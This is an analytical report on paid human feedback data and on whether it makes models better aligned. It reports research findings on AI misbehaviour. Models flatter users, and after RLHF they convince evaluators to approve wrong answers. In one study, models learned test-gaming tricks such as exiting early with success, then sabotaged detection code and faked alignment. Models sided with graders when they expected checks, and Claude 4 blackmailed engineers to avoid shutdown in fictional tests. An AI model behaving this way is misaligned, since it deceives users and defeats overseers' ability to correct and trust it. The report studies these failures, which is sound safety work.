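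The claim that this trade is the largest commercial market for alignment therefore holds if the safety share is 20% or 50%, and probably if it is 5%. It would be in doubt only if the market, the safety share and the vendors' lead over specialist testers were all at the low end. The categories also overlap, because the $10 billion may already include red-team labour that developers buy from specialists.

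Philanthropic funding is a tougher comparison, though it isn't a commercial market. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main donors gave to AI safety in 2025 and are likely to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. A few grants appear twice because one fund gave money to another, and many of the 2026 figures are estimates, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

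Nearly half of the increase comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. A year's commitments can be larger than what grantees spend that year, because some grants cover several years. Redwood Research, for example, will receive more than $70 million over two years.

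If safety work made up 5% of vendors' sales, those safety sales would be smaller than philanthropic grants in both years. They would be $200 million of the $4 billion market in 2025, against $570 million in grants, and $500 million of the $10 billion market in 2026, against $1.85 billion. The safety share would have to be about 14% in 2025 and almost 19% in 2026 to match the grants. At 20%, safety sales would be slightly larger than the grants, and at 50% they would be far larger.

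Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That money would go to every kind of cause, but if 5% of it went to AI safety, it would add $2 billion a year, equal to a fifth of a $10 billion data market.

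Donors fund research, training programmes, policy work and new organisations, and they usually want others to learn from the results, whereas a developer that buys safety ratings can keep them secret.

### Which share is most plausible

The older datasets allow a rough estimate of safety's share of spending. Suppose demonstrations and ratings still account for a third of spending, with environments, professional rubrics and tests making up the rest. If 10–27% of that third concerns safety, as in Meta's and Anthropic's data, safety accounts for 3–9% of the whole market. Red-team labour and safety criteria in professional tasks would raise that share, while replacing human safety labels with AI feedback would lower it.

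The assumption that ratings make up a third of spending is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The same calculation gives 1–3% if ratings are a tenth of spending and 7–18% if they are two-thirds. A share of 50% looks implausible on the narrow definition, because safety would have to dominate even the older products and account for much of the coding and office work that vendors describe as their main source of growth.

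The estimate is much higher if reliable instruction-following counts as alignment. Nearly all demonstrations and ratings would qualify, since the helpfulness data that made up about 90% of Meta's set taught the model to do what users asked. On the assumption above, demonstrations and ratings account for a third of a $10 billion market, or $3.3 billion. If a tenth of the remaining spending paid for data that taught models to follow rules and respect approvals, the total would be $4 billion, or 40% of the market. That is more than twice what philanthropists expect to give in 2026.

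The broad definition creates a problem for vendors, though, because it would also count part of developers' spending on computing as alignment. Larger models usually follow instructions better too, and developers spend far more on computing than on data. Vendors could cite InstructGPT to argue that data is the more direct way to teach a model to follow instructions, but that argument depends on how much the data improves a model's behaviour, which spending figures don't measure.

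## Whether bought human judgement makes models better aligned

Human judgement can make a model better aligned, but it also passes on the mistakes of the people who give it. InstructGPT's annotators produced a model that followed instructions better and invented fewer facts. Later experiments found that ratings also reward flattery, that hurried evaluators approve convincing wrong answers, and that environments with loopholes can teach a model habits far worse than cheating on a test. Most of these experiments used public datasets or people the researchers recruited themselves, so the results apply to vendors' products only as far as vendors' annotators and engineers make the same mistakes.

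### Why raters reward flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

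To find out whether human ratings were a cause, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning when the others stayed equal. The model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

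Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer won, though truthfulness helped too. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Even a small, steady bias can become part of how a model usually answers, because reinforcement learning pushes the model towards anything that raises its score over many thousands of answers. The same bias would hardly matter in one conversation.

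Sharma and colleagues also wrote up 266 common misconceptions and paired each with two replies. One reply agreed persuasively with the false belief, and the other corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. This happened even though the crowdworkers did not hold the false beliefs themselves and so were not being flattered.

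The reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 did worse on the hardest misconceptions, scoring the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. Anthropic had trained this reward model partly on AI feedback, but only for harmlessness.

The effect on the finished model was mixed. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and during that stage it became more likely to bias its feedback and to repeat users' mistakes. When the researchers used the same reward model only to choose the best of up to 32 answers, some kinds of sycophancy became less common.

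Some of the raters' preference for agreement is also legitimate, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, separated deserved agreement from undeserved. They used a language model to classify what the user had claimed and how far each answer went along with it, and its verdicts matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. They applied it to three public datasets:

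| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Difference | Difference when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
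| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In most pairs from the two newer datasets, the answers agreed with the user equally. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred agreement in the last column, where it was least deserved. That supports Edwin Chen's complaint about the leaderboard, now called LMArena. Anthropic's crowdworkers showed much less of this bias, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that resisted the user.

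So people who rate answers don't necessarily reward flattery, and a vendor could plausibly sell ratings that discourage it. But the three datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so the choice of raters may not explain the whole difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and checking, before training, that a dataset contains enough cases where the best answer contradicts the user.

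Rubrics can also reward flattery. The same study picked 20 values that seemed likely to mislead an automated judge, including supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps, undeserved agreement was about three percentage points higher with emphasis than with suppression. Putting a description of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising undeserved agreement by seven points across 14 models. Buying better labels would not directly remove that cause.

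### Wrong answers that convince paid evaluators

Flattery is fairly easy to notice once an evaluator knows to look for it, but even a careful evaluator may accept a wrong answer backed by plausible evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes such answers more common. They had models answer questions about a long passage and argue for their answers, and also write programs. They hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

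RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their work more often. They also accepted far more of the wrong answers:

| Task | What the model trained on | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
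| Programs | the two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more convincing statistics and quotations, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy for evaluators to find.

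The training had serious flaws, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut off the passages so early that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passage. Under these conditions, the model being trained could raise its score only by sounding right. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, because human judges often lack full information too, but their paper had not mentioned this.

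When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was gaming the reward. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not hire evaluators, so they have not shown how people would have judged the resulting model. Their result still removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

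The results from human evaluators are more robust. The evaluators did have the passage, and they still approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed and is too long to read carefully in three. If an annotator costs $45 an hour, a three-minute judgement costs $2.25 and a 15-minute one costs $11.25, so a developer that pays for the cheaper judgement may be buying a measure of how convincing an answer looks.

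### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model

The best-known case of a model learning to flatter involved unpaid ratings from OpenAI's users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

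The update had added a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes together probably weakened the company's primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but doesn't say where the primary signal came from. OpenAI draws its rewards from several sources, so bought ratings may well have helped restrain the flattery. If so, the episode counts in the vendors' favour, and either way it isn't evidence that bought ratings caused the problem.

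Before the release, OpenAI also had to choose between careful and casual judgement. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's automated tests also gave good results, though none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users and the tests and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

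### Why training too hard on a reward model backfires

Even a good reward model makes errors, and training a model hard to score well exposes them. Suppose a developer has a model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If there are four answers, the winner will probably be good, but if there are 60,000, the reward model may overrate a mediocre answer enough that it beats every good one. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

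Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller reward models. They could then improve answers against a small reward model and look up what the large one, which defined true quality in this experiment, thought of the result. When they chose the best of n answers, true quality followed this formula:

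true quality = d × (a − b × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the starting model usually writes; a describes how useful the reward model is at first, and b how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different formula, but true quality again rose and then fell.

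The table uses invented values, with a set to 1 and b to either 0.25 or 0.20, as it might be for a reward model trained on more data:

| Answers to choose from | d | True quality if b = 0.25 | True quality if b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
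| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The reward model's score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. With the weaker reward model, true quality peaks at about 150 answers, and by 60,000 it has fallen almost to its level at four. With the better reward model, the peak is a quarter higher and comes at about 1,400 answers, but quality still declines after that.

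More data did help in these experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, and beyond that point they all improved. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model was less useful, since it had about the same effect as stopping training early.

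The benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with and without errors in the labels, and found that the gain in true quality grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. A developer with a large dataset would probably do better to look for cases it doesn't cover than to buy more comparisons of the same kind.

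Both studies also leave out the problem that Sharma and colleagues described, which is that people can prefer the wrong answer. Each study treated its stand-in for people as the measure of true quality, so neither could show the effect of such errors. A reward model trained on unlimited data from real annotators could still reproduce their mistaken preferences.

### When cheating on tasks leads to worse behaviour

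A model gains less from flattery when its training environment checks work by running tests, but it can exploit mistakes in the tests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write the expected test results into their code, train on data reserved for testing, or play down problems in their work. The obvious risk for a vendor's customer is a model that has learned to cheat instead of to program.

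The harm can be much greater. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model early in its development documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments that they knew had loopholes. One way to cheat was to make a program exit with a success signal before the tests could fail it.

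The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and then behaved badly in situations unrelated to programming tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such misbehaviour, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

One explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating also takes on other traits associated with cheats. The remedies the researchers tried support this explanation. When they told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still cheated but no longer misbehaved in other ways. Closing the loopholes also prevented the wider misbehaviour.

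Anthropic had made cheating more likely by describing the tricks and choosing weak environments, so the study does not show how often this happens in normal training. Another study, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, from a 2026 machine-learning conference, trained models in four games with built-in flaws, such as a reward they could tamper with or work they could grade themselves. The models often learned to exploit the flaws even though nobody had told them to.

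Environment vendors can therefore affect alignment even if they sell nothing labelled as safety. If a vendor misses a loophole in an accounting task, a model trained on that task could become less trustworthy outside accounting. Developers that order environments resistant to reward hacking reduce this risk, whatever their motive.

### Varied training and models that aim at the grader

A model can also do what a task requires because it has worked out what the grader rewards. Researchers call this reward-seeking, as distinct from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that sees how to rig its tests, suspects that a grader would notice, and so writes honest code. The model might have cheated if it had thought nobody would check.

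Since the two motives can produce identical work, they are hard to tell apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a project by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a compact style of Python code while users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer a longer style. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

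grader gap = share of compact code when the grader favours it − share of compact code when the grader opposes it

If the first copy wrote compact code 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured users over the grader would have a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward-hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

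A further test used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than early ones did. When two other authorities disagreed, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between how often the model sided with each stayed close to zero throughout the run.

The same was true of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief affected the early version much less.

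This is strong evidence about one training run, but the result may not hold for others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The difference may come from the amount or kind of training, or from the models themselves.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives one reason to expect the effect to grow. It sets out a mathematical theory of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

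Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, each local trick has only 100 chances, while working out what the grader rewards still has 10,000, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the next. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy model, similarly finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

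This matters to vendors because much of what they sell is variety, as developers keep replacing tasks that have become too easy for their models. If the prediction is right, a developer could buy only well-made tasks and still get a model that acts to satisfy graders. No vendor could foresee this from its own product, because only the developer knows the full mix of training tasks.

But doing what the user wants also works across environments. Where the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, trying to help the user and seeking reward earn the same amount, however varied the environments are. Reward-seeking earns more in tasks where the grader is wrong, so closing loopholes should still help. It might not be enough, because a model could learn to think about graders simply by being in training so often, and even a perfect grader would not correct that.

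Varied training data can also make models safer. In Anthropic's study of cheating, ordinary safety training with chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training reduced the problem. So a developer that buys a thousand new kinds of office task but limits its safety data to chat takes a larger risk than one that varies both. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers also test for reward-seeking during training, while they can still change what the model learns from.

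### Haste, disagreement and hidden use of AI

Haste is the easiest cause of bad labels to understand, and vendors can partly control it. Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so they could not measure how many mistakes the limits caused. But an annotator who earns a fixed sum per task, or loses pay after a set number of minutes, has a reason to rush. The lawsuit against Surge alleges that the company set time limits of this kind. If it did, the limits are a problem for Surge's customers as well as its workers.

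Disagreement between annotators is harder to interpret, because they can agree on a wrong answer. When Wen's evaluators judged the same programs, their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.49 with the right answers. This suggests that they were making the same mistakes, which a vendor that checks quality by comparing annotators would not catch.

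Annotators' random mistakes do less damage than the biases they share. Suppose 90% of careful people would prefer answer A, but annotators click the wrong button a fifth of the time. A will still win 74% of comparisons, and with enough comparisons a reward model can learn that A is better. But if most annotators prefer confident prose, and B is the more confident answer, more comparisons will strengthen the reward model's preference for B.

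The same applies to taking a majority vote among several people. If five people each have an independent 70% chance of judging correctly, the majority will be right 84% of the time. After RLHF with the first reward model in the table above, Wen's evaluators judged only 41.5% of answers correctly. A majority of five such people would be right 34% of the time, so voting would make the labels worse.

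Annotators who secretly use AI create another kind of shared mistake. In a 2023 experiment, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model. The task was low-paid writing, and vendors that test and monitor professionals may have much less of this problem. But the researcher who asked Barber and Denain how anyone could rule it out had good reason to worry. When this happens, the customer pays for an independent human opinion but gets a model's output, including its errors and preferences, which it could have bought directly for far less.

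Whether experts are worth their price depends on the task. In 2008, Snow and colleagues compared experts with Mechanical Turk workers on simple language tasks, and found that the average of about four workers was as good as one expert at judging the emotion in a headline. Expertise mattered more on the much harder questions in GPQA, a 2023 multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Rein and colleagues found that experts in the subject answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields managed 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, though they spent more than half an hour on each question and could search the web.

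A crowd can therefore replace an expert in judging tone, but not in checking a claim about organic chemistry. These trials measured how accurate the answers were, but not how training on them affects a model. To measure that effect, a developer would have to spend equal amounts on expert labels and crowd labels, train a copy of the same model on each set, and compare how honestly the copies behaved.

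### Evidence that good data helps

Most of the newer experiments show that bad data does harm. This is weaker support for vendors than it may seem, because a developer can avoid a flawed environment or a biased set of ratings by not buying it. Vendors need evidence that their data makes a model better than it would be without it. InstructGPT provided such evidence for models that had never been taught to answer questions, but developers now start from much better models.

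Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions gives some idea of how much models could improve with better judgement. They had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, then used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best. About 75% of the chosen replies still endorsed the false belief. When a perfect judge of truthfulness chose instead, about 25% did, because for some misconceptions the model never wrote a truthful reply. The reward model's judgement therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. No vendor can supply a perfect judge, but the result suggests that one who checks facts could prevent many of these failures.

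Training aimed directly at good conduct has also had some success. In 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that tested traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The models improved on a broad range of alignment tests, including many unlike the training situations. OpenAI did not publish its data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depended on human experts.

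*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the work with open models and AI-generated scenarios. The replication succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, after only 100 training steps. The model behaved better in subjects it had not trained on and was harder to corrupt with prompts that asked it to play a harmful character. The gains were much weaker on two other models.

Samyani and Jozdien suggest two reasons, which have opposite implications for vendors. Their synthetic scenarios may not have been good enough to teach those models anything, in which case better models will need better data, perhaps written by skilled people. Or newer models may already do so well on these tests that even excellent data would produce little improvement the tests could detect.

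## How far AI feedback can replace paid people

AI feedback has replaced much of the routine human rating of model answers, and ratings of harmlessness were among the first to be replaced. People still write the rules, decide the hardest cases and check the AI's ratings, but this takes far fewer hours. Vendors' sales have still kept growing, because developers want expert work in more and more fields. AI is therefore replacing much of the work that vendors could most easily call alignment, while the growing demand is mostly for work that teaches models to do jobs.

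### Constitutional AI and the labels it kept

*Constitutional AI* dates from 2022, when models were much weaker, but developers still use its basic design. Anthropic wanted to train a harmless model without asking anyone to label harmful answers. It started with a model it had trained only for helpfulness, using human ratings, and gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. When a prompt asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app for doing it.

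Anthropic then had the same model criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. In the new answer, the model called the idea an invasion of privacy and warned of legal trouble. The model revised each answer four times, using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 each time. Anthropic then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

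The second stage replaced the human rater. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model picked the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. One principle asked which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Anthropic recorded the probability that the judging model gave to each answer, which preserved how close the choice was. It trained a reward model on these probabilities and then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

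Anthropic also tried letting the judge reason step by step before choosing. This pushed the judge's probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the model trained on its verdicts gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, and a 60% preference to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4. With the limit, the reward model could still learn which answer was better without learning a large gap between their scores.

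Anthropic still needed people to make all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, which were 43% of the reward model's data. The judge model made the other 182,831 comparisons, which were for harmlessness. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the prompts for the harmlessness comparisons, and a model produced the rest by imitating those prompts. Surge's workers made another 18,409 comparisons to test the finished models, so a vendor earned money even from a project that removed human labels for harm.

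Those workers found the new model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, but the test favoured the new model. The human labels came from a period when crowdworkers often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". By the time of the test, Anthropic wanted models to explain their refusals and told the testers to prefer explanations. New human labels might have worked just as well, but collecting them would have taken time. A developer using a judge model can rewrite a few principles and have the judge rate everything again.

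### Human and AI ratings side by side

Google ran a more direct comparison the following year. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained copies of a small model on ratings either from people or from a larger model, PaLM 2 L. People then judged the results:

| What people judged | Trained on human ratings | Trained on AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
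| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they liked both about equally on summaries and helpfulness.

Lee and colleagues tested the AI judge only on pairs of summaries where the human rater had been confident. It agreed with the human choices 78% of the time, while people had agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. The human figure probably includes harder pairs, which would make the judge look better by comparison.

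The equal results are also a little surprising, because the reward model trained on AI ratings predicted human choices about helpfulness 67.8% of the time, against 76.0% for the one trained on human ratings. Perhaps both reward models were good enough to improve a weak starting model, or perhaps the evaluators couldn't see the remaining differences. Wen's experiments showed that people often approve convincing wrong answers, so two models that people like equally may not be equally accurate.

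Developers can also combine AI and human ratings by sending only the hard comparisons to people. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a project mostly by Microsoft researchers, began by having GPT-4o rate every comparison. The researchers then trained a reward model on those ratings and looked for comparisons where its scores gave little support to GPT-4o's choice. GPT-4o had probably misjudged many of these, so they replaced its ratings with people's. They trained the next reward model on these corrections and on the ratings that GPT-4o had most likely got right. After several rounds, they used the final reward model to rate the whole dataset again.

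Xu and colleagues then trained models on each set of ratings and measured how often their answers beat those of a common starting model:

| Who rated the training data | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people rating a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people rating a chosen 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

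The human raters were essential, because reward models that went through the same rounds without them stayed at about 75% accuracy. But choosing the right comparisons mattered more than adding human ratings in general.

A real project might need more than 7%. The human ratings came from existing public datasets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another AI model, judged the final answers. The data may also have been unusually clear. On conversations from the same Anthropic collection, Xu's reward model matched human choices about 90% of the time, while Lee's reached only 72–76% even when trained entirely on human ratings.

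### Training on written rules today

Both leading American developers now train models on long written rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants instead of listing separate principles. Claude uses it to write training conversations and example answers, and to rank possible answers. This shows that a model can do such work, but not that it does all of it, because Anthropic does not disclose how many human ratings it still buys.

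Anthropic tested how much this kind of data can achieve. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to gaps in the safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat data and did not cover agents using tools. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

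Conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma worked much better. Claude wrote the user's question, improved it, drafted a reply and then rewrote the reply using the relevant part of the constitution. Training on three million tokens of these conversations cut the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewriting step.

A vendor could have sold Anthropic similar data. Three million tokens is about 2.2 million words. If a professional wrote 500 words an hour and the vendor charged $130 an hour, the order would cost about $570,000. Anthropic's researchers still had to write the constitution, design the process and try many versions of the data, but they did not need hundreds of contractors.

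According to Lambert, OpenAI used its deliberative alignment method to train reasoning models such as o1 to refer to written safety policies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how others have adapted the method. Each risky prompt belongs to a category of harm that has a written policy. A teacher model reasons about the policy and answers the prompt, and another model learns to imitate both the reasoning and the answer.

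This method can work with very little data. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of it, uses about 1,000 examples and eight policies based partly on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Meta's safety dataset for Llama 2 had about 100,000 comparisons. The two datasets were used to train different models in different ways, but a developer that can write down what it wants may need far fewer examples.

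OpenAI also wants its models to follow a general rulebook, the Model Spec. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement came from changes to the Spec after the older models were trained. The scores don't measure how much of the rest came from AI feedback, human ratings or more capable models.

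NVIDIA provides the clearest evidence that human ratings are still useful. Lambert reports that it combined AI feedback with human preference data from Scale for several of its open Nemotron models. NVIDIA can run AI judges as cheaply as anyone, so it presumably thought Scale's ratings added something. Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, but expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually. He also notes that many companies regard their human data as a major technical advantage.

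### The price of 100,000 comparisons

In 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10, while a leading model can make one for less than a cent, according to Lambert. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 for a person and $0.06 for GPT-4. The table applies both sets of prices to 100,000 comparisons. In the mixture, a model rates everything and people rate 7% again, as in Xu's experiment:

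| Who rates | 2023 prices | 2026, human rating at $1 | 2026, human rating at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $67,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A model | $6,000 | under $1,000 | under $1,000 |
| A model, with people rating 7% again | $10,700 | under $8,000 | under $71,000 |

These totals leave out the cost of training annotators, setting up the judge and fitting new reward models between rounds. The gap also widens when several people rate each pair. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three annotators rated every pair among nine answers to a prompt for about ¥150. GPT-3.5 did the same job for ¥0.32, less than 1/400 of the price.

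A university or a small startup may be able to run a project only if it saves that $99,000. A developer that spends billions on computing would hardly notice the saving, and has more to gain from getting new ratings quickly when it changes its rules.

Splitting the rating between people and a model could hurt some vendors and help others. If a developer sends people only 7% of the comparisons and pays the same price for each, the vendor loses 93% of the order. The price would have to rise about fourteenfold, from $1 to $14, for the vendor to earn as much as before. But at $130 an hour, $14 buys six or seven minutes of a specialist's time, and a difficult question about tax or medicine can easily take longer. A developer could therefore replace most of its crowdworkers with a model, give the hard cases to specialists and spend more on people than before.

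### Shared mistakes and checks on the judge

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise (random error) and low bias, while AI ratings have low noise and high bias. A judge model that scores a certain style higher will do so consistently, even over 100,000 comparisons. But the rule understates human bias, since crowdworkers and leaderboard voters share a taste for agreeable answers. A developer that switches to an AI judge may therefore be replacing one set of biases with another.

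Some of an AI judge's biases are easy to find. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, usually the first. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56%. Lee and colleagues reduced this bias by asking twice, once in each order, and averaging the results. A judge's preference for its own answers, which Lambert also mentions, is harder to cancel out.

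Asking one model many times is also a poor substitute for asking many people. When Lee and colleagues averaged one AI judge's answers over 16 separate lines of reasoning, its agreement with human choices fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much they let the reasoning vary. The extra reasoning may have been worse, but averaging still didn't correct the model's mistakes as it sometimes does with independent raters.

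Better models should make many of these errors rarer. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human choices on summaries 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. But a more capable model isn't always a better judge of conduct. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write their advice conversations because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. They also found that selecting good examples with Anthropic's reward model worked even worse than asking a language model to do it. They think the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in those situations.

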